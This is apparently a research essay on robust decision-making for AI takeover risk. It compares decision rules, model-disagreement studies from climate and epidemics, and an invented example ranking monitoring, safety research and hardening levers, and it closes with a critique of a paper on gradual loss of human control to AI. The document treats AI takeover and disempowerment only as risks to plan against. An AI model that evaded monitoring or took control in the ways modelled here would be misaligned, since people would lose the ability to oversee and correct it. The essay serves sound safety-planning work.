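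For each model, Rennels and colleagues calculated the schedule of cuts that gives people the highest expected welfare. They ran every schedule in every model, producing 10,000 results. No other schedule on the list can beat a model's own schedule in that model, so they compared how badly each schedule does when a different model is right. They chose the schedule with the smallest worst-case regret, a rule known as minimax regret.

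The robust schedule reaches net-zero carbon dioxide emissions in 2050. The fastest single-model schedule does so in 2040, but about 80 percent take until after 2050, and 30 percent take until after 2100. Someone who trusted one model picked at random would therefore probably reach net zero later than under the robust schedule, possibly by more than 50 years. The robust schedule is also stricter than the ones from close approximations of DICE2023 and GIVE, two widely cited models.

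Fast cuts do well in this test because mistakes in one direction cost much more. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much causes on average four times as much regret as emitting that amount too little. In the worst cases, the ratio is about 15. Under the robust schedule, peak warming averages 2.2°C across the 100 models and never exceeds 2.6°C. Across all 10,000 combinations, the average is 2.6°C and the maximum is 5°C. (These figures already average over the uncertain parameters within each model, so a single run could be hotter.)

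Rennels and colleagues also gave all 100 models equal weight and calculated the schedule with the best average welfare. That schedule reaches net-zero emissions nearly 30 years later than the robust one. But choosing the schedule with the lowest average regret from the original list again gives net zero in 2050.

The second result is only weak support for the first. A schedule's average regret is the average welfare of the best schedules, which is the same for every candidate, minus its own average welfare, so ranking by average regret gives the same order as ranking by average welfare. The slower schedule would have had the lowest average regret too, but it was not among the 100 candidates. A lever test can have the same problem, because a compromise that no single model recommends may do better on average than every lever on the list.

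### How much does timing matter?

The climate study provides the strongest evidence on timing. In one of its five damage estimates, a hot year slows economic growth permanently, while the others include only a loss in that year. The models with permanent effects produce most of the largest regrets. This timing assumption about how long harm lasts, together with the projections of population, growth and emissions, explains why the robust schedule is so fast.

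The Ebola comparison is less informative. Its agreement is no evidence that a lever ranking would survive a change in timing, because Li and colleagues did not vary the date on which an intervention starts. Where a published model had rates that changed during the outbreak, they fixed those rates at their starting values or at values without intervention. They also left out limits on hospital beds, because few of the models included them. Beds that arrive before the wards fill up might help far more than beds that arrive afterwards, but the study could not have detected this difference.

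In their tuberculosis comparison, Sumner and White varied how soon infected people fall ill, but they covered only one kind of treatment, so there was no ranking to reverse.

Other studies show that the timing of a policy can decide how well it works, though they don't compare rankings across models. *Reopening California* (Nascimento de Lima, Lempert and colleagues, 2021) tested 78 plans for lifting COVID-19 restrictions under a wide range of assumptions. Plans triggered by a fixed number of cases could do worse than plans whose trigger changed over time. Burton and colleagues use a single model of electricity systems and find that, globally, regional price policies explain less of the uncertainty than two other factors together: delays in building plants and connecting them to the grid, and the fall in prices when renewables all generate at once. In India, packages that partly phase out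 some power sources are more robust than other packages, but long delays still hinder them. A takeover lever that depends on new laws or secure data centres may be just as sensitive to delay.

An epidemic also gives modelers time to correct a ranking. *Real-time decision-making during emergency disease outbreaks* re-examines the 2001 foot-and-mouth outbreak in Britain and the 2010 outbreak in Miyazaki, Japan. It ranks control measures for each of the first five weeks using only the data available by then, and compares these rankings with those based on the complete data. Probert and colleagues report that the relative effectiveness of the measures can become clear reasonably early in an outbreak, even when the projections at that point differ greatly in size. In *Adaptive Management and the Value of Information*, Shea, Tildesley and colleagues (2014) argue for building such learning into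 outbreak policy. A gradual loss of control might allow some of this, but a sudden takeover would leave no time to revise the ranking.

### Models that are wrong together

Unlike takeover modelers, epidemic modelers can compare their projections with past outbreaks. Webb and colleagues recommend giving more weight to models that match the data, but a match is only an indirect check on a policy ranking. A past outbreak shows what happened under the measures people used, and nobody can observe the same outbreak under the alternatives. Webb and colleagues also warn that a model with a poor record under past policies may still be the more plausible one for a new policy.

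Without data to test models against, agreement between them is weak evidence that they are right, because models that share a wrong mechanism will also give similar results. Webb and colleagues combined six foot-and-mouth models to estimate how many days vaccinating within 1 km would take off an outbreak. They gave less weight to models whose results were far from the rest, which assumes that models with the right mechanisms will give similar results. The estimate was 44.5 days with equal weights (95 percent interval −4.2 to 104.3) and 32.8 days with the new weights (0.2 to 88.2). The new interval just excludes zero, so vaccination appears to help, but the reweighting added no new information about the disease.

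Probert and colleagues note that several early COVID-19 models were adapted from influenza models, an approach experts considered appropriate at the time. The new virus behaved very differently from influenza, particularly in children and in people without symptoms, so a large group of adapted influenza models could have agreed closely and still been wrong about closing schools.

Recruiting more teams helps only if they bring different assumptions. Probert and colleagues report that 16 teams contributed projections to a study of how American counties could reopen. *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty*, a case study from early in the pandemic, draws on methods for reducing cognitive biases in this kind of exercise. Probert and colleagues favour open invitations over hand-picking models, because whoever picks them may share the field's blind spots. But open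 invitations don't guarantee variety. Sherratt (2024) warns in a doctoral thesis on outbreak modelling that such collaborations are vulnerable to sampling bias, which may limit the validity of their combined results.

A few similar models can distort a ranking more when the top policies are close. In the foot-and-mouth case, when the goal was a short outbreak, Probert and colleagues changed the winner by adding only one or two models that always favoured the same measure. Adding models with random votes had much less effect, because random errors tend to cancel out instead of adding up as shared errors do. Even with ten times as many random models as real ones, the original winner came first more than 60 percent of the time.

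The 100 models in the climate study also share a source for the cost of cutting emissions, an earlier edition of DICE. The two versions of that cost differ mainly in whether removing carbon dioxide from the air becomes possible after 2050 or after 2100. If that edition's costs are too low, all 100 models are wrong in the same way, and testing the schedules against one another can't reveal it. Rennels and colleagues say they had few compatible cost estimates to choose from. Their schedules also never change as people learn more, which may make an early commitment look better or worse than it is.

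Takeover modelers have even fewer independent sources. Gan's three-lab model and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* start from the same AI Futures Project example and use the same formula for how safety knowledge reduces the hazard. If both find that an early pause works well, this should count as little more evidence than either result alone. The same finding from EleutherAI's equations, which use different inputs, would be stronger evidence, but someone would first have to find a slowdown and an outcome that both kinds of model can represent.

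A modeler can check for this problem by listing the sources of each model's equations and most important numbers, then removing all the models that share a source as a group. In the Ebola comparison, this check changed which policy ranked first.

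## What should be chosen when the ranking depends on timing?

A team that can fund only one lever needs a rule for combining its results under different timing assumptions. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, sets out three prominent rules. Applied to catastrophe probabilities, they are:

1. Give each timing assumption $s$ a probability $p_s$ and choose the lever with the lowest average, $\sum_s p_s P_i(s)$.
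2. Work out each lever's regret under each assumption, $R_i(s) = P_i(s) - \min_j P_j(s)$, and choose the lever whose largest regret is smallest. This is minimax regret, the climate study's rule.
3. Choose the lever whose highest catastrophe probability is lowest. This is the worst-case rule.

With equal weights on the early, even and late patterns, the invented example gives these results:

| Lever | Average risk | Largest regret | Worst case |
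|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring surge | 41.1% | 25.3 points | 50.0% |
| Safety research | 34.4% | 14.8 points | 44.1% |
| Hardening | 40.5% | 15.9 points | 40.5% |

Research has the lowest average by six points. It also wins on regret, but only by about one point. Its largest regret comes from the early pattern, where the surge would have been better, and hardening's comes from the late pattern, where research would have been better. The worst-case rule picks hardening, because research leaves a 44.1 percent risk if the danger comes early. (The regrets use unrounded probabilities, so some differ by 0.1 from the margins given earlier.)

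In *Robustness Metrics*, McPhail, Maier and colleagues trace disagreements between decision rules to three choices: whether a rule uses results or regrets, which assumptions it counts, and how it combines them. For the invented pair of policies from Eisenhauer and colleagues, the worst-case rule picks the policy with the better minimum score, while minimax regret and a uniformly weighted average both pick the other one.

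The worst-case rule is sensitive to the overall level of danger because it uses only each lever's result under the assumption where that lever does worst. If the late pattern's baseline were 90 percent instead of 50, the worst cases would be 61 percent for research, 82 percent for hardening and 90 percent for the surge, and the rule would select research instead. This is a weakness in timing tests, because the choice could depend on whether the modeler refitted the alternative models to the same baseline. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, point out that a single disaster scenario can decide the worst-case choice even if the options barely differ in it. Minimax regret avoids that particular problem.

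### Should the assumptions have weights?

The case for weighting the scenarios rests partly on theorems that began with the statistician Leonard Savage in 1954. As Anderson and Zachary summarise them, anyone whose choices satisfy certain reasonable conditions acts as if they were assigning probabilities to the scenarios and maximising expected utility. A rule that implies no probabilities will therefore violate at least one of those conditions in some situation.

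The worst-case rule picks hardening, even though no set of weights on the three timing patterns gives hardening the lowest average risk. A team could do better by tossing a coin to choose between the surge and research. Before the toss, its probability of catastrophe would be 36.7 percent if the danger came early, 39.2 percent if it came evenly and 37.3 percent if it came late, all below hardening's 40.5 percent.

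One objection is that nobody can justify the weights, since there are no past takeovers to learn from and the experts disagree. Manski, who has long criticised policy analysts for "incredible certitude", says some decision-makers don't find it credible to put a probability distribution on the possibilities. Equal weights don't solve this. Rennels and colleagues note that weighting climate models equally assumes there is no reason to think one model likelier than another, which isn't always true. Public bodies also have a practical reason to avoid weights, since a mechanical rule makes it harder to accuse them of favouritism.

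But a planner who refuses to assign weights still has to judge which assumptions to list. Leaving an assumption out has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero. Including it under minimax regret or the worst-case rule may let it decide the outcome, however unlikely it is. Anderson and Zachary conclude that planners often replace arbitrary probabilities with a similarly arbitrary choice of very few scenarios.

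This reply seems right, and the team can also choose with less precision than the objection implies. Suppose the team gives some weight to the early pattern and splits the rest equally between the other two. Research then has the lowest average risk unless the early pattern gets more than 54 percent, so people who give it 10, 30 and 50 percent can all agree on research. I would therefore start with weighted averages and use the other two rules as checks.

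### How the lists decide the choice

National Grid, which ran Britain's electricity system, used minimax regret in 2015 to recommend how much generating capacity to secure for the winter of 2019–20. It considered 19 scenarios (five core scenarios and 14 variations) and recommended 47.8 gigawatts. Anderson and Zachary show that the two most extreme variations determined this figure. The other 17 scenarios could have changed without affecting it, as long as none became more extreme than those two. In 2021 the government's panel of technical experts expressed concern about how extreme the two deciding scenarios were.

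Two scenarios were enough because National Grid was choosing a single quantity. When choosing $n$ quantities, at most $n+1$ scenarios determine the answer if the costs behave smoothly enough. This limit does not apply to choosing from a list of separate projects. Anderson and Zachary give an example with three projects and five scenarios in which dropping any one scenario changes the choice.

In the takeover example, the even pattern doesn't affect the minimax regret choice, but the other two do. Without the late pattern, the surge wins, with a largest regret of 9.3 points. If the team instead keeps all three patterns and adds a fourth, in which all the danger falls in the first six months, research's largest regret rises to 17.7 points and hardening wins with 15.9. Hardening wins whether the team gives the new pattern a 1 percent or a 50 percent chance. Geressu, Siderius and colleagues (2022),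 in *Evaluating the sensitivity of robust water resource developments to climate change scenarios*, find a similar dependence in water planning, where designs optimised for robustness differ in important ways between groups of climate scenarios.

The choice also depends on which levers are on the list. Suppose the list gains a slightly stronger surge, which cuts the hazard by 55 percent instead of 50 percent for 12 months. This lowers the best achievable risk under the early pattern to 26.8 percent, so research's largest regret rises to 17.3 points and minimax regret switches to hardening. It doesn't choose the stronger surge, which has a regret of 25.3 points. A team that wanted hardening to win could therefore add a lever it never meant to use. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) uses a condition that limits this problem by requiring that options which are never strictly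 the best don't affect the choice among the others. Under that condition, the team mainly needs to scrutinise the levers that rank first under at least one timing assumption.

Anderson and Zachary suggest a compromise in which planners rank scenarios by likelihood without giving exact probabilities. Suppose everyone agrees that the even pattern is at least as likely as either the early or the late pattern. For each lever, the team finds the weights within those limits that make the lever's average regret largest. That maximum is 7.4 points for research, 11.0 for hardening and 17.3 for the surge, so research's lead is no longer narrow. If the team adds the six-month pattern on the same terms, research still has the lowest maximum, at 10.8 points compared with 11.1 for hardening.

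### When is it worth finding out first?

Perfect information about timing lowers the average risk by 4.9 points here. No timing information could lower it by more, because that figure assumes the answer is certain and arrives before the danger starts.

Suppose instead that the team uses no lever until the answer arrives, then starts the best one. Every month of waiting leaves some danger uncovered and delays the research:

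| Months of waiting | Average risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 29.5% |
| 3 | 32.9% |
| 4 | 34.0% |
| 5 | 35.1% |
| 6 | 36.1% |
| 12 | 42.1% |

Starting research immediately, with no further information, gives 34.4 percent. Waiting is therefore better only if the answer comes within about 4.4 months. After a year, the early danger is over, and the team would have done better to start any of the three levers at the beginning. In December 2025, Kokotajlo expected little evidence about takeoff speeds to appear within a year, which is a reason not to wait.

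The team can usually act while it investigates. Suppose it starts research at once and learns at month 6 whether the danger is early. If it is, the team moves the money to the surge and keeps the knowledge gained. Otherwise it continues the research. The average risk is then 32.1 percent, four percentage points lower than if the team had waited idly for those six months. This works only if the money can move quickly. A team that has to sign a three-year contract has more reason to wait, but only if the answer is likely to come soon.

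### Likely scenarios and useful ones

Levers should be compared by their average risk reduction across the timing assumptions, weighted by how likely each assumption is. Suppose the early pattern has a 60 percent chance and the late pattern 40 percent. The surge cuts the risk by 20.7 points in the early pattern and by nothing in the late one, for an average of 12.4 points. Research cuts it by 5.9 points in the early pattern and 25.3 in the late one, for an average of 13.7. Research is therefore the better choice, even though the surge is better in the more likely pattern.

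Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, a newsletter edition of the note on arrival dates discussed earlier, makes the same distinction between a scenario's probability and its "leverage", the expected impact of acting if that scenario comes true. For work against takeover, leverage is the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of a future without a takeover. A ranking by catastrophe probability leaves out the value of that future.

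The note's authors, Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, estimated this value for each of its three arrival dates. Their figures are roughly the chance of a near-best future if no takeover happens:

| Estimate | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| MacAskill | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Taylor estimates that preventing one point of takeover risk in the 2035 world is worth as much as preventing 1.29 points in the 2027 world. MacAskill's estimate is 1.54 points. They think experienced researchers who can start now may well prevent enough extra risk in the 2027 world to make up for this difference, while funders probably have more leverage nearer 2035, because large sums take time to spend well.

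Taylor and MacAskill say their estimates could have put the highest value on short timelines if they had used a slightly different model or done the same exercise on another day. Much of the fall in value after 2035 comes from their view that authoritarian governments will have more influence if AI arrives later, a view others may reject. Their general point doesn't depend on these numbers.

Adding leverage can reverse a decision. A post for Multiplier considers whether someone should spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree that would make them 40 percent more effective from 2029 to 2036. The author places 15 percent of the important decisions about AI before 2029, 45 percent between 2029 and 2036, and 40 percent later. Weighting the person's work by those shares gives 63 with the degree ($1.4 \times 45$) and 60 without it ($15 + 45$). The author then supposes that work before 2029 has three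 times the effect of work between 2029 and 2036, and that work after 2036 has a third of that effect. After the weights are rescaled to total 100, the scores are 61 with the degree and 87 without it. The author says these multipliers may be totally wrong.

Adding a multiplier like this to a simulation can count part of the leverage twice, because the simulation already calculates how much each lever lowers the risk under each assumption. The extra factor should include only the parts of leverage that the simulation leaves out, such as the value of the future or the work that other people will do.

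### Packages and sequences

Most governments and funders will use several levers, and a ranking of single levers doesn't rank combinations. Someone with money for two might pick research and hardening, which have the lowest average risks in the example. If the levers' effects on the hazard multiply, the pairs give:

| Pair | Early | Even | Late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and surge | 25.3% | 27.9% | 24.7% | 25.9% |
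| Research and hardening | 35.4% | 27.2% | 19.1% | 27.3% |
| Surge and hardening | 22.9% | 35.2% | 40.5% | 32.9% |

The best pair includes the lever that ranks last on its own, because the surge covers the months before research has produced much. Of the three pairs, this one also has the lowest maximum regret and the best worst case. These figures would change if the levers interfered with each other, for example if the surge drew staff away from research.

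Minimax regret can even recommend each of two projects on its own but recommend against doing both. Anderson and Zachary describe two identical projects, each of which costs 3 in one scenario and saves 4 in the other. When each project is judged alone, it should go ahead, because the largest regret is 3 with it and 4 without it. When they are judged together, the largest regret is 6 for doing both, 8 for doing neither and 4 for doing one, so the rule selects only one, although the projects don't affect each other.

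A team with money for one lever can also split it between two. Manski shows that a planner who can give different treatments to different parts of a population will divide the population under minimax regret if neither treatment is sure to be better. A takeover lever acts on everybody at once, so the closest equivalent is dividing the budget. Suppose half the money buys a surge that cuts the hazard by a quarter, and the other half buys research whose effect grows half as fast as it would with full funding. The catastrophe probabilities are then 37.9, 38.3 and 35.8 percent for the early, even and late patterns. The largest regret is 11.1 points and the worst case is 38.3 percent, both lower than with any single lever. But the average is 37.3 percent, which is higher than if all the money went to research.

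The order in which levers are used also matters. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, argues for preparing for short timelines first, because people can change their plans if AI turns out to be further away, while switching in the other direction is harder. A commenter in the forum discussion *broad timelines* also expects work aimed at short timelines to remain useful on long ones. Delaney makes an exception for work such as community building, which needs years of consecutive effort and can't be rushed at the end. Forethought also warns that deferring some long-term work has a downside.

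Suppose a team can run only one lever at a time and has enough money for 12 months of the surge and 24 months of research, which stays useful after it ends. If the surge goes first, the risk is 29.3 percent when danger comes early, 35.9 percent when it is spread evenly and 33.4 percent when it comes late, for an average of 32.9 percent. If research goes first, the corresponding risks are 44.1, 32.0 and 15.5 percent, for an average of 30.5 percent. Starting with research is better under equal weights and minimax regret, while starting with the surge is better under the worst-case rule.

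## How should the results be reported?

Readers of a timing test will disagree about when the danger of AI takeover comes, so a single recommended lever is useful to only some of them. It's better to report separate conclusions, with the conditions under which each holds. People who use economic models of drugs have asked for something similar. In *A multi-stakeholder survey on communicating cost-effectiveness uncertainties to stakeholders*, which concerns the American drug-assessment body ICER, respondents wanted less emphasis on point estimates, and one suggested that reports might open with the areas of uncertainty.

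### One row per conclusion

Each conclusion belongs in one of four classes:

- *Holds in every test*: the claim is true under every timing assumption tried, by more than the tie cutoff, and the uncertainty intervals exclude zero.
- *Depends on an assumption*: the claim is true in some versions of the model and false in others. The report names the assumption responsible and gives the switching point if there is one.
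- *Too close to separate*: the gap is below the cutoff, or its interval includes zero.
- *Untested*: nobody ran a version of the model that could show whether the claim is true.

Here are five conclusions from the invented example, with gaps below five points counted as ties:

| Claim | Class | Holds when | Fails or reverses when | Not tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardening lowers the catastrophe probability | Holds in every test | Danger is early, even or late | In none of the tests | Attackers finding ways around it |
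| Research beats the surge | Depends on an assumption | Less than about 63% of the danger comes in months 0–12 | More than that comes in months 0–12 | Knowledge becoming obsolete |
| Research lowers the catastrophe probability by at least 5 points | Depends on an assumption | Danger is early, even or late | All the danger comes in the first six months (3 points) | Knowledge becoming obsolete |
| Hardening beats the surge if danger is even | Too close to separate | The gap is only 3.4 points | The surge lasts more than 18 months | Differences in cost |
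| Research beats hardening if people lose control gradually | Untested | Unknown | Unknown | Any gradual version of these levers |

The 63 percent figure needs a note. It depends on the assumption that the rest of the danger comes in months 24 to 36, and it ranges from 47 to 73 percent across the research growth rates tried earlier.

"Hardening helps" is a claim about the *sign* of its effect compared with no lever, "research beats the surge" is about *rank*, and "at least 5 points" is about *size*. One of these claims can fail while another holds. Research lowers the catastrophe probability under all three patterns, but as the danger moves from early to late, its rank rises from last to first and its effect grows from 5.9 to 25.3 points.

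The size of an effect also depends on the baseline risk, although the ranking in this example does not. If the danger comes late, research lowers the probability of catastrophe by 5.8 percentage points from a baseline of 10 percent, and by 29.0 points from a baseline of 90 percent. A report that gives only effect sizes will therefore be hard to use for readers who assume a different baseline.

Signs can reverse too, since the cap on capability did worse than no lever in one version of the example.

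It also helps to keep each claim narrow. "Research ranks first" holds until about 63 percent of the danger comes in the first year, but "research, then hardening, then the surge" already fails at 50 percent. *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) reports the same problem in a re-analysis of an earlier study, where combining the results of several statistical models into one conclusion made the outcome more likely to change with the choice of method.

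That paper repeated the analysis in 3,072 ways and sorted the outcomes into four classes of its own: full replication, unconfirmed results, opposite results and failure to fit a model. About a third of the analyses gave at least one result opposite to the original study's. In another third, at least one of the four models failed to fit. If the paper had left those cases out, readers could not have known how often the method failed.

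### Multiverse analysis

Timing is only one of the choices that could change a row in the table. The team also chose how to measure the outcome, whether to refit each model, how strong to make each lever and how small a gap to call a tie. A multiverse analysis repeats the work under every defensible combination of such choices and reports all the results.

Psychologists introduced the multiverse method in 2016 and tried it on a published claim that a woman's religiosity depends on her fertility and relationship status. They found 120 reasonable and consistent ways to prepare the data from the first of the two studies behind the claim. Only 7 gave a statistically significant result, and the published analysis was one of them. In the second study, 88 of 210 did, and the results depended heavily on whether women who were dating one person counted as single. The multiverse therefore also showed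 that future studies needed to ask about relationship status more precisely.

Running all 128 combinations of the seven timing choices is already a multiverse analysis. Running each alternative model both with and without refitting gives 255 versions, since the original needs no refitting. Measuring the outcome in two ways gives 510 comparisons for each pair of levers. The extra comparisons can show that a ranking that seemed sensitive to timing actually changed because of refitting, or because the team averaged $H$ instead of the catastrophe probability.

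A dated list of assumptions can't replace comparing results across different ways of measuring the outcome, because a team could commit in advance to one arbitrary measure and never learn what the others would have shown.

The results need a chart because 510 numbers are too many to read in a table. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) uses a chart with two panels. The upper panel shows the estimated effect for each combination of choices, with its interval and the number of trials out of ten that finished. The lower panel shows which choices produced each estimate. For a pair of levers, the upper panel could show the margin between them, sorted from largest to smallest. If all the negative margins sit above "danger begins early" in the lower panel, the reader can see that the pair's ranking depends on that assumption.

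*Making Uncertainty Visible* also shifts its focus in each round towards the models that work better, which keeps the analysis manageable. A timing test can do the same, as long as the report still includes the models that don't fit.

The main danger is that readers will treat the share of results as a probability. Research ranks first in two of the three original timing patterns. If the team adds the six-month pattern, research ranks first in two of four, even though the world hasn't become less favourable to research. Adding alternatives doesn't necessarily improve the analysis, either. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) warns that too many alternatives, or poorly justified ones, can hide meaningful effects, and that no multiverse is the "correct" one. The chart should therefore show which assumptions change the result, and the text should avoid sentences like "research won in 67 percent of models".

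### What to disclose

The table and chart are only useful if readers can see how the team produced them. The report should disclose:

- every timing assumption the team tried, including late additions and any it dropped, with the reasons;
- every failed fit and the values at which it failed, as Gan does for short takeoff periods;
- the parameters the team held fixed, those it refitted, and the target it refitted them to;
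- any lever that the team left out of a re-run;
- the number of parameter sets, the number of runs for each lever under each assumption, and whether the runs were paired;
- the code, the random seeds and a script that reproduces the published tables.

In the invented example, the six-month pattern was added late, and leaving it out would make the case for research look stronger. The list of omitted levers matters because readers may otherwise assume that "the ranking held" refers to every lever in the original table.

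The code should let readers change how the simulation models timing, as well as its parameters. A slider for the length of takeoff doesn't let someone test the view that the danger starts at a threshold or continues after the last milestone. The simplest solution is to put the capability path, the hazard and the stopping rule in separate functions, so readers can replace one without rewriting the others. In *Surrogate endpoints in cost-effectiveness analysis for use in health technology assessment*, a focus group participant asked for this kind of access to drug models, so they could change them and test scenarios themselves.

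It's also worth reporting who or what wrote the code. Gan discloses that Anthropic's Claude helped derive the algebra and write the simulation, and that Gan checked all of its output. If AI help isn't disclosed, two teams could believe their models were independent when both had accepted the same mistake from the same system.

Existing guidance covers much of this list. Chaturvedi, Bartz and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines on reporting and assessing dynamic mathematical models of infectious diseases*, reviewed 53 publications, most of them from health economics, that advise modelers on how to report studies or judge their quality. The review has one item for whether a study states its structural assumptions clearly and another for how it assesses the uncertainty they cause. A paper that describes its equations in full but never tries different ones can do well on the first item and badly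 on the second.

Of the 37 reporting guidelines in the review, 34 cover parameter uncertainty. Code availability gets less attention, and is one of a group of items that each appear in at most half of the 53 publications. Guidance alone may not change much, though. When Chaturvedi and colleagues checked 100 recent infectious disease modelling studies, only one reported following a guideline. Governments also produce guidance. Britain's AQuA Book, for example, is meant to promote transparency about assumptions and uncertainty, according to the Government Actuary's Department's *How we wrote the AQuA Book* (2025).

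Some structural assumptions are too hard to test. *The implications of policy modeling assumptions*, which compares models of a German tax on sugary drinks, recommends that modelers at least report and discuss them. The table's last column is for this. The paper also shows that a simple extra assumption can sometimes stand in for missing detail, so testing a rough version of a gradual takeover may be better than marking it "untested".

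The report should put tests of parameters and tests of structure under separate headings, so that readers can see which kind of uncertainty each result addresses. *Economic and organizational impact of oral versus intravenous and subcutaneous administration*, a study of leukaemia drugs, does this well. It varies 23 parameters one at a time, then draws 22 of them together 10,000 times, then runs 13 scenarios with different structural assumptions.

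Many fields are weaker on structural uncertainty. *The state of macro-energy systems research* reports that energy modelers have historically paid less attention to it than to uncertainty in parameters. *Insights into the quantification and reporting of model-related uncertainty across different disciplines* audited seven scientific fields and found that none fully considers every source of uncertainty in its models.

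### A robustness claim that goes too far

A recent paper on gradual loss of control shows what can go wrong when a report doesn't separate the two kinds of test. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that governments which focus on visible crises will hand more and more decisions to AI, until people can no longer take them back. The central equation is

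$$C_{t+1} = C_t\,(1 - \delta D_t - \alpha u_t)$$

where $C_t$ is people's capacity to contest and change AI recommendations in year $t$, and $D_t$ is the share of decisions they delegate to AI. The variable $u_t$ is 1 if their capacity goes unused that year and 0 otherwise. Capacity erodes at rate $\delta$ through delegation and at rate $\alpha$ through disuse. A second equation makes delegation rise as crises get more attention and as human capacity falls.

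Sahoo tries three pairs of values for $\delta$ and $\alpha$ and reports how long capacity takes to fall below a threshold that Sahoo considers irreversible. The times range from 8 to 50 years. Sahoo concludes that three findings are robust: the threshold exists, standard measures such as registers for contesting AI decisions only delay crossing it, and people must completely redesign their institutions to avoid crossing it.

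All three scenarios use the same two equations, and the first largely determines the answer. It multiplies capacity by a number that is never above 1, so capacity can never rise. As long as some erosion continues at a steady rate, capacity will eventually fall below any threshold. A measure that reduces the erosion without stopping it can therefore only delay this, whatever values Sahoo gives the two parameters.

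To see how much depends on this, suppose that institutions can also rebuild capacity by hiring and training people, which adds $0.25\,C_t(1-C_t)$ each year. The 0.25 is invented. Even if people delegate every decision and never use their remaining capacity, it now settles at $1 - (\delta+\alpha)/0.25$ of its maximum, or at zero if that number is negative:

| Scenario | $\delta$ | $\alpha$ | Sahoo's time to the threshold | Long-run capacity with rebuilding |
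|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.03 | 0.02 | 40–50 years | 80% |
| Baseline | 0.08 | 0.09 | 15–20 years | 32% |
| Aggressive | 0.15 | 0.15 | 8–12 years | 0% |

The three scenarios no longer end at the same value. A measure that halved both kinds of erosion would raise the long-run figure from 32 to 66 percent in the baseline scenario and from 0 to 40 percent in the aggressive one. In Sahoo's equation, the same measure would only delay the decline.

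Sahoo may be right that lost capacity rarely comes back. The paper's main evidence is that American federal spending on prevention, adjusted for inflation, fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 and didn't recover when the economy did. But spending is an indirect measure of capacity, and the evidence covers only one country over one period. The figures also need checking, because Sahoo says that prevention fell from about 86 to 52 percent of total federal spending, but $150 billion is 86 percent of only about $174 billion, far less than the federal government spends.

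With the baseline values, Sahoo reports 18 years to the threshold with no measures, 25 with standard ones and 38 with protected budgets for prevention. Sahoo ranks the complete redesign first because it lasts beyond the usual planning period and lets capacity recover. The published equation can't produce a recovery, so this result must rely on something Sahoo doesn't specify. Sahoo also gives no separate times for these measures under the other two pairs of values, so readers can't check whether the ranking holds.

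The test does support the narrower conclusion that, if lost capacity can't return and erosion continues, the date when capacity reaches the threshold depends heavily on the two erosion rates. Of the four classes, that date belongs under "depends on named parameters". The claim that capacity reaches the threshold belongs under "holds in every test", with a note that the tests never changed the equations. The need for a complete redesign is "untested", because nobody has compared the measures in a model where institutions can rebuild. Sudden collapse is also "untested", and Sahoo acknowledges that the model can't represent it.
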